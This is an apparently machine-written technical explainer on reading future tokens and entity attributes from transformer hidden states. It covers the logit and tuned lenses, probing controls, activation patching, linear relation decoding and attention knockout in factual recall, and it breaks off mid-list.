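# Reading future tokens and entity attributes from a transformer's intermediate states

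## Hidden states, layers and how they are read as words

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, and their core training task is to predict what comes next. To make one prediction, a transformer computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every word of the text. Researchers can often use the numbers for a single word to recover words that the model will output several steps later, or facts about a person or company that the text has just named.

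Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its questions include how a transformer's hidden states come to carry information about future words, how far ahead that information reaches and why training produces it. A harder question is whether being able to read a future word in advance means the model is planning, that is, holding the word and shaping the text towards it. The word may instead be readable only because information that helps predict the next word tends to help predict later ones too. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works and of the tools for looking inside it.

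### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models that recur in this research, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token in a text has a numbered position. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector at every position. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, while GPT-J has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, so a ten-token text in GPT-J has 280 hidden states.

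A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here h is the hidden state, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The formula leaves out some rescaling. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because every sublayer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back in. What one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

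The MLP sublayer computes its output at each position from that position alone. The attention sublayer moves information between positions and, as Geva and colleagues point out, is the only part of the network that does. It has several heads, each of which assigns weights to the positions it may draw on, mixes their vectors in that proportion, transforms the mixture and adds the result at the current position. A mask limits each head to the current position and earlier ones, so if a hidden state holds a future word, the layers must have inferred it from the text so far rather than copied it from a later position.

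After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the state at the final position. It multiplies the state by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, to get one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. To generate text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats the process. States at earlier positions don't change, and new positions can use them through attention.

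As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, each hidden state has two numbers, and the final state is (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 0.72 |
| York | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 0.27 |
| Paris | (−1, 0) | 2×(−1) + 1×0 = −2 | 0.01 |

The most likely output is New. York is also present in the state, because the second number contributes only to York's score. The example simplifies one from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with New and then York. The toy score shows a recurring ambiguity. A score of 1 could mean that York is a weak rival for the next position or that York belongs one position later, and the unembedding doesn't have separate columns for these two cases.

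### Vocabulary projection

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the last layer. A hidden state from the middle of the network has the same length as a final one, so the same unembedding applies to it:

scores(ℓ, i) = norm(h(ℓ, i)) · U

U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. This calculation is called vocabulary projection, or more commonly the logit lens ("logits" are scores before softmax). It comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The final scores depend on the current state plus everything the remaining layers will add to it. The projection sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at the current layer.

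On GPT-2 the results mostly made sense. The first few layers often gave nonsense, the next ones words of roughly the right kind, and from the middle onwards a fair guess that later layers refined. After "model with 175", for instance, intermediate layers favoured "million", while the final layer settled on a comma. (The real text continued with "billion".)

The projection need not produce readable words. According to the post, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and make the same predictions, but the projection would then return gibberish throughout. The shared sum makes this unlikely. Each layer only adds to the sum, and the unembedding acts on the total, so a layer can add its contribution to the prediction directly in the form the unembedding expects. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one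 big one. The post presents this explanation as plausible but incomplete, because the input token seems to vanish from the projection almost at once, when one would expect it to fade.

Interpreting a hidden state as a guess at the next token works least well in early layers. A state there has had little processing, and much of what it holds is material for later layers. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses. If the toy state is given a third number, making it (2, 1, 5), and every unembedding row has a zero in third place, the scores do not change and the projection does not show whatever the 5 stands for. Similarly, on a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low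 in the projection until the very last layers. The network must have kept some record of the word before then, which the projection did not show.

The logit lens also works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Even where the output looked sensible, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the mismatch with the model's own average output was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. This is partly due to drift, meaning that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart.

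Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a small learned correction in front of the projection:

scores(ℓ, i) = norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ, i) + b(ℓ)) · U

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b. If some layer of the toy model stored the same content with its two numbers swapped, as (1, 2), the plain projection would give York, but a tuned lens would learn the matrix that swaps them back. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. They left the true next token out of the training objective so that the lens would gain nothing by learning facts the model lacks. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the plain projection did, and with much less bias. It also seems to rely on much the same features as the model. When they erased directions from the states at one layer of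 Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89).

For finding future words, though, the tuned lens's training target is a drawback, because it rewards information about a word due three positions later only to the extent that it helps predict the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also reports evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps of a computation more than the plain projection does. Both methods are best treated as starting points. Future Lens extended the idea to later tokens, and the Jacobian lens of 2026 ranks tokens by a state's average effect on present and later outputs.

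### Probes and their controls

Vocabulary projection can only return tokens. To look for anything else, such as the tense of a verb or whether a statement is true, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes a hidden state as input and predicts the property. They collect states from many texts, label each with the right answer, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. The simplest probes are linear and compute a weighted sum of the state's numbers. Others add a hidden layer and can detect more complicated patterns. High accuracy on the test states means that the property is decodable.

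A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may reflect the probe or the data more than the state. The easiest safeguard is a simple baseline. Pal and colleagues compared their decoders of future tokens with a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. The bigram model got 20.1% of tokens right at one position past the next, so a decoder with 25% accuracy would have revealed little about the state.

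*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a more searching check, the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from the generation before transformers, to label words by part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. Random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing which word got which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's control score shows that it can learn almost any labeling, so its slightly higher score on the real task does not make it a better test of what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity.

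This is also a reason to limit a probe's capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed accuracy on the real task (97.2%) but lowered the control score to 80.6%. But a probe that is too simple can miss information stored in a complicated form.

Researchers still use control tasks, and their choice of control depends on which shortcut a probe could take. One control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave every state at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, to test whether probes were merely detecting that position.

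A probe can pass all of these checks and still find information that doesn't help the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of the networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same network design was trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When training started from random vectors instead, accuracy dropped to around 61%. These networks were not transformers, but in any architecture, information can remain in a state because it arrived with the input and nothing removed it.

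### Patching, steering and what the model uses

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change a hidden state and watch the output. In patching, the replacement state comes from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its internal states, then runs the second and replaces one of its states with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved state carried information about the landmark that later layers use. The two prompts share the same language and grammar and need the same kind of fact to complete them, so none of these can explain the shift. For the same reason, the experiment gives no information about parts of the network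 that treat both prompts alike.

A component may still be part of the mechanism even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda give a counterexample. If the answer requires two components at once, patching the right content into only one changes nothing, because the other still has the wrong content. The reverse experiment, which patches wrong content into a run that was going well, would detect both. However, it can miss components when either of two is enough, since the intact one compensates for the damaged one. Real models do contain such backups, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

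Steering adds a chosen vector to the state while the model generates text:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average state on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that do not; another option is the weights of a linear probe. In the toy model, adding (−1, 1) to the state (2, 1) gives (1, 2), and York overtakes New, with probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.26. Steering is good evidence that a direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because the added vector may push the state somewhere it would never normally go or work through a route the model does not ordinarily use. The toy model is an extreme case, because a large enough push along York's unembedding row will always produce York, whatever the model was computing before.

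Experimenters can also remove information. In amnesic probing, they delete the direction that a probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still hold a second copy of the information.

As a working rule, decoding shows that information is present, but only an intervention shows that the model uses it. Recent experiments support this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the hidden state into thousands of candidate features. Only about 12% of the top-ranked features mattered to both the probe and the model's True or False answer. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. When the team chose the features on one half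 of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The experiment also covered only one probe on one model. However, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, where category relations were often reasonably easy to decode but the directions that encoded them had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

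The states a probe can decode are not always the ones that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the states at the same positions changed the answer, even though the count was hard to decode from them.

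## What builds up at the last token of an entity's name

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by Apple", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is "is owned by" and the attribute is Apple. The subject's name often takes several tokens. Pietro Mennea, an Italian sprinter, becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the last one, nea, is the first position where the model can use the whole name. The state there starts as the vector for a word fragment, but by the middle layers researchers can often read a person's nationality or profession from it, even if the text has not yet mentioned either. Geva and colleagues call this build-up subject enrichment.

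### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues studied enrichment in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. At every layer they applied vocabulary projection to the state at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the list for Iron Man included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, layer 25 gave Jr, Sr, era and Clarence, while layer 35 gave Hockey, NHL, Rangers and Oilers.

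To score these lists, they built a reference set for each subject. A keyword search returned 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, and they kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or title, about 58 per subject for GPT-2. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and dropped duplicates, common words and very short tokens. This left about 1,150 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the percentage of the top 50 tokens that appear in this set:

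attributes rate = 100 × (matching tokens among the top 50) / 50

The reference set covers roughly 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so 50 tokens picked at random would have a rate of about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, the rate was much lower at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the prompt.

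Little of this comes from the static embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. The average embedding of a name's tokens scored 4.1 in GPT-2 and 11.5 in GPT-J. Some tokens, such as iPod in "iPod Classic", are informative by themselves, so the team also scored each token separately and kept the best score for each name. Even this gave only 19.3 in GPT-2 and 28.6 in GPT-J.

### Relatedness, truth and projection error

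The rate measures whether the tokens belong to the subject's general topic, so a rate near 50 does not mean that half of them are true attributes of the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. A paragraph about Sukarno's diplomacy could easily mention Thailand, and the token would then count as a match. A true attribute missing from the retrieved paragraphs would count as a miss.

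Attributes encoded at an entity's name can be mistaken for predictions of later words. If a text names Sukarno and mentions Jakarta a few words later, a decoder could find Jakarta in the state at the name. But it could find Jakarta there just as easily if the text went on to discuss something else.

The projection is another possible source of error. It works poorly in early layers, so the rate could rise because the projection becomes more accurate, even if no new information is added. Geva and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where the projection is more reliable. This argument is reasonable for the overall trend, but it doesn't establish when a particular fact becomes available.

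### Which sublayers add the information

To find out whether attention or the MLPs supply the attributes, Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout. They set the outputs of one kind of sublayer to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at a fixed later layer. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

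Both measurements use the same layer and the same projection, so differences in projection quality between layers cannot explain the gap. But zeroing ten MLPs is a drastic change and, like steering, may push the state outside its normal range.

The content of the MLP outputs gives some further support. Each output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the team projected the most heavily weighted ones to the vocabulary. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, the high-scoring words for a vector in layer 4 included violin, rehearsal, opera and composer. For the rocket company United Launch Alliance, those for a vector in layer 1 included jet, aircraft and rockets. Many subjects could share these broad topics. The team picked the examples by hand and did not measure how common such vectors are.

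The division between MLPs and attention varies across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models by knocking out five layers at a time. Their score also accepted words close in meaning to the reference tokens. Early MLPs again mattered most in most GPT models and in LLaMA 3.1 8B. In most Qwen models, and in LLaMA 3.2 3B, blocking early attention caused a marked drop. In a different test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, however, disabling the most influential MLP layers removed 84% of the measured effect, compared with 8% for attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the small attention figure to information bypassing the blocked layers.

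They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention, but a knockout cannot show whether early attention stores a fact or only assembles the name. Early attention has to bring the first parts of a name to its last token. Without that, an MLP would receive only "nea" and have little chance of retrieving anything about Pietro Mennea.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of dependence in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first attention sublayer in a damaged run gave a recovery score of 0.24, restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. No single MLP had an effect above about 0.03. Intervening on ten layers at once also produced a second, later peak that was an artefact of the window. By the same reasoning, a ten-layer knockout in GPT-2 can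 show that a group of layers matters, but not which layer holds a given fact.

### Linear relation decoding

Vocabulary projection returns whichever tokens score highest and offers no way to ask for a particular attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a separate decoder for each relation. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the state at the last subject token after some middle layer, and let F(s) be the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". F passes through many layers and is not linear in general. For many relations, though, a simple formula comes close:

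F(s) ≈ β W s + b

Each relation has its own matrix W and fixed vector b. The number β adjusts the scale. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a fixed vector is called an affine map.

Hernandez and colleagues derived W and b from the model's own behaviour. Near an example subject with state s₀, calculus gives an approximation:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = J s + [F(s₀) − J s₀]

J is the Jacobian at s₀, the matrix of how fast each number in the output changes as each number in s changes. J estimates W, and the part in brackets estimates b. The team averaged both over eight example subjects. The resulting changes were too small, partly because the model rescales its states, so the team multiplied W by β, which they set once per model. This procedure doesn't train a probe to learn the task from labeled answers, which removes much of the worry that control tasks address.

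They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. A map is faithful for a new subject if its top token matches the model's. In 48% of the relations, the maps were faithful for most subjects. The same method worked much less well on static embeddings, which is further evidence that the early layers add something. The method failed badly on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

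The maps also work in reverse. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the team took the difference between the final states for Cat Stevens and Miles Davis, used an approximate inverse of W to convert it into a change in s, and added that change to s for Miles Davis. For almost all relations, the success rate of such edits was higher than the map's faithfulness, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

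An attribute can be read from a model's intermediate states even when the model won't write it. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. GPT-J nearly always repeated the falsehood and ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. A linear map applied to the intermediate state at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

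Linear decoding and projection also differ in the layers where they find attributes. For the sport a person plays, the linear map worked in GPT-J from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which its faithfulness fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers discard attributes to make room for the next-token prediction. In line with this, the fall disappeared when they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name. The attributes rate, by contrast, keeps rising in the upper layers. In GPT-J's projected lists for Mark Messier, "hockey" is absent at layer 13 and present at layer 17. Projection may therefore show some attributes well after they become available, and a higher rate near the top of the network need not mean more facts are accessible there.

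In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why linear maps work for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The team built a decoder from the neutral prompt "… is known for" and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Although this decoder used no information about the relation, its score correlated with the maps' agreement rate (0.74 across 28 relations). The correlation was weaker but still positive in six other models. The likely explanation is salience, meaning that a linear map works when the name readily evokes the answer. When OLMo wrote freely about the subjects, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities and the right father for 11% of people.

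The attributes rate did not predict faithfulness in any of the seven models, with correlations between −0.55 and roughly zero. So a state can favour many related words without making a particular fact easy to decode.

The maps are also less specific to their relations than they appear. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and split each map into a part that depends on the country and a part that is fixed for the relation. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries, and still did for 12 when they replaced its country part with the one from the largest-city map. The fixed part alone gave no correct capitals. The country part seems to supply general information about the country, and the fixed part seems to select the kind of answer.

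Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible conclusion by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps transferred well, including those for the gender associated with an occupation or a university degree. They argue that the maps extract broad properties, such as an associated country, rather than distinct relations.

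The 48% figure depends on the method and the data. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) calls the Jacobian estimate crude and finds that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. Scoring only the first token of an answer can also overstate a map's accuracy. OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied. Ambiguous names cause errors that understate it. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral decoder returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

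### Recovering the name itself

If the last token stands for the whole entity, its state might also contain the earlier tokens of the name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* by feeding the state back into the same model as an input, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They trained one vector per layer and left the model's weights unchanged.

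The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, without access to the original text. As a control, the team trained new vectors to recover arbitrary sequences of three tokens, and Phi-2, one of the best models, recovered only 9%. Its success with names therefore doesn't reflect a general ability to recover preceding tokens. But part of the score comes from the last token alone, because some names have only one token and others can be identified from their ending. Phi-2 recovered 33% of names from that token's static embedding, compared with 64% from the best middle layer.

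A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length in tokens. For frequent names, a middle-layer state was usually enough to regenerate the full name, almost as if the name were a single vocabulary entry. For rare names, the state often lacked part of the name. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the surrounding text, its score rose to 93%. Attention can copy a rare name from the earlier tokens, so a model has little need to store it in one state.

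Averaging the states of all the name's tokens, instead of using only the last one, made the name easier to recover but a landmark's country harder to decode with a linear map. So the last token is a better source of facts about an entity than of the exact wording of its name.

### Several routes to the same fact

The 2023 knockout experiments removed blocks of layers and measured a broad collection of related words. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced individual facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each model. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the state at the name after a given layer, copied it into all later layers, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Across facts, this layer averaged 4.6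 of 32 in LLaMA and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or more layers.

Next they searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none could be removed without losing the answer. Only the layers on the path processed Merkel's state, while the skipped layers received states from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, though not always consecutive ones. The path skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen. When they allowed paths to end later in the network, they found a different working path for 80% of facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18.

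Hochman and colleagues also found that the state at the end of a path is necessary but often insufficient. When they replaced it and the states above it with another entity's, the models lost the answer in more than 99% of cases. But when they supplied only that final state to the later layers and gave the earlier layers another entity's states, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later positions evidently use information from several stages of enrichment, so a decoder that examines one layer may miss part of what the model uses.

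The models could usually retrieve an attribute even when the entity's full name could not be recovered. Along the main paths, the full name could be recovered for only 13% of entities in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen. This test used a fixed prompt, whereas Morand and colleagues used a trained vector, so its lower success rate may partly reflect a weaker decoder.

The search was greedy, extending each path by the longest skip that still worked, so it probably missed many valid paths. The alternative paths it did find work under intervention but may play no part in an ordinary run. Their depth also depended on the test. In LLaMA, the average endpoint moved from layer 14 to nearly 18 when the skipped layers no longer received another entity's states.

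### The geometric account

A common view of the MLPs is that they act as lookup tables, with the subject as the key and the fact as the stored value. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe an alternative in which the subject's vector already contains its facts. For a subject x with R relations, the idea is roughly:

s(x) = B₁a₁(x) + B₂a₂(x) + … + B_R a_R(x)

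Here a₁(x) could be the vector for the person's birthplace and a₂(x) the vector for their occupation. Each matrix B places its attribute in a separate part of the space. When the prompt names a relation, a small MLP selects the matching part and suppresses the others. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way using vectors whose number of dimensions grows with R times the logarithm of the number of subjects. For a fixed set of relations, doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a constant number of dimensions.

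Small models trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects developed this structure, and a linear map could recover each attribute from the subject's vector. In the most direct test, the researchers froze the MLP, invented new facts and rebuilt the subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP then retrieved a substantial share of the new facts, which a table of the old facts could not do. In models with too few dimensions, between 78% and 84% of mistakes gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, which also fits the account.

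For pretrained models, the evidence is correlational. The researchers trained linear probes on five language models to predict attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. On a separate benchmark of Wikipedia facts, the probes ranked the correct first token highest 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was lower at the input embeddings and typically peaked 50% to 80% of the way through the network. Pretrained models therefore seem to build most of the structure over many layers, whereas the one-layer model keeps it in the embedding.

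### What survives of the 2023 account

Later work supports the original account of where enrichment happens. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early attention and MLP sublayers at the entity's tokens contribute to recall in every language model it tested. But in three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, only later layers at the end of the prompt contributed when the entity appeared as a picture. The early process can therefore depend on whether the entity is presented as text or as an image.

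The evidence also still supports a role for early MLPs in GPT models and several others, but they are not the only components involved. Attention contributes more in some Qwen models, and retrieving a single fact usually takes several layers. It is harder to defend the idea that one finished state contains everything needed for the answer, because that state often fails without the earlier ones.

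The geometric and lookup accounts can both be true. Rohweder and colleagues propose that lookup-like computation in the early and middle layers builds the enriched state, and that the geometric account describes how attributes are arranged within it. This fits with attributes becoming easier to decode in deeper layers, but nobody has yet shown by intervention that large pretrained models use the same selector as the small ones.

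## How the requested attribute reaches the answer

In "Beats Music is owned by", the model predicts the next token from the state at "by", but Apple is stored at "Music", the last subject token, as one of many attributes. Geva and colleagues describe recall as a three-step process in which early layers enrich the subject's state, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the requested attribute from the subject. Later work supports much of this outline but differs on how the relation selects one attribute from the rest.

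### Attention knockout

Only attention moves information between positions, so an experimenter can test whether a connection matters by blocking it. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. Within a head, the weight that position i gives to position j is:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [score(i, j) + M(i, j)]

M is the mask that stops a position from attending to later ones. Its entries are 0 for permitted pairs and minus infinity for forbidden ones, which get no weight because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. For a knockout, the experimenter sets extra entries to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Suppose a head at "by" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Music", 0.3 to "owned" and 0.1 to "by" itself. Blocking "Music" changes the weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The head still produces an output, but without direct access to the subject.

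The team blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could have passed through the next one. They moved this window through the network. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. This order held whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence.

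Most of the subject information comes from the last token of the name. When the team left only that token open, the prediction usually survived. When they blocked it and left a different subject token open, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

The order of the two stages is better established than the size of the drops. GPT models depend heavily on the first position in a text, whatever word is there, and in "Beats Music is owned by" that position is part of the subject. When the team left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation across layers 5 to 20 had lowered the probability by about 20%, but lowered it by less than 5% with the first position unblocked.

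Knockout can also miss indirect routes. Information about Beats Music could move to "owned" in one layer and from there to "by" in another, without using the blocked connection.

### Extraction events

The knockout results show that the last position needs something from "Music", but not what. It could be Apple itself or more general information from which later layers work out the owner. Geva and colleagues therefore applied vocabulary projection to the output of each sublayer at the last position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final answer:

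top token of [a(ℓ, last) · U] = top token of the final prediction

The test for MLPs is the same, with m in place of a. In GPT-2, at least one attention sublayer produced an extraction event in 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. The attention events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking the subject did the most damage, so attention often moves the attribute itself there.

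These events depend on both the subject and the relation. In GPT-2, the share of queries with an attention event fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the team blocked the subject's tokens, and to 31.5% when they blocked all the other tokens. The events also depend on enrichment. When the team fed subject states from early layers to the attention sublayers, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

The attention sublayer must select the attribute rather than just copy the subject's state forward. A copy would rank Apple first only if Apple were already the top token in the state's projection. The team checked the subject state behind each event and found that the answer's average rank in its projection was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In the attention output, the same token ranked first by definition.

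An average rank can be misleading because a few very poor ranks can raise it a lot. A poor rank in the projection also doesn't mean the state encodes the attribute weakly, since linear relation decoding can recover attributes that projection misses. Some of what looks like attention heads selecting an attribute may instead be the heads converting it into a form the unembedding can use.

As in the enrichment experiments, the team used only CounterFact queries that the models answered correctly, so the results can't show which step fails when a model answers incorrectly. They also scored only the first token of each answer, so "Wash" counted as "Washington".

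### Attention heads as tables of facts

An attention head transforms the states it attends to with its value and output matrices, whose product is W_VO. If a head puts all its attention weight on a position with state h, its output is h · W_VO.

This makes a head's matrix a linear map from subject states to outputs, much like the maps that Hernandez and colleagues estimated for whole relations. Geva and colleagues turned it into a table of word pairs by putting the model's embedding matrix E on both sides:

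G = Eᵀ · W_VO · E

In this formula, each column of E is one token's embedding. The entry of G for the pair (iPod, Apple) measures how much the head would raise the score of Apple if it attended to the bare embedding of iPod. For one GPT-2 head in layer 37, the strongest entries for iPod include Apple, Macintosh and MacBook. Another head, in layer 33, links "ito", the last part of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to pitcher.

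For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the top ten entries in any attention head's table for any token of the subject's name. It was in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the matches came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least 10% of queries each, and their tables contained hundreds of subject-attribute pairs. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention parameters store facts, contrary to the common view that only MLPs do.

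The tables are only an approximation, because a head in layer 37 receives a state that 36 layers have already changed, not a bare embedding. Most extraction events had no match, even though the test accepted any token of the name.

Many of the pairs are also too general to count as facts about a particular subject. One head in layer 31 links "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, and "oglu" to Turkish. These associations are good for guessing nationality from a name, but they can't establish the nationality of a particular Sven. The tables are better evidence that heads store broad associations than that they store individual facts.

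### The additive account

In the three-step account, the last position uses the relation to query the subject for one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, propose that the model mostly adds up separate pieces of evidence, none of which needs to identify the answer by itself. Some pieces favor words associated with the subject, and others favor words of the right kind.

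Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can multiply each component's output by the unembedding to see how much it adds to each token's score. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could measure how much of a head's contribution came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

They applied this to Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts that covered ten relations, and found four kinds of contribution:

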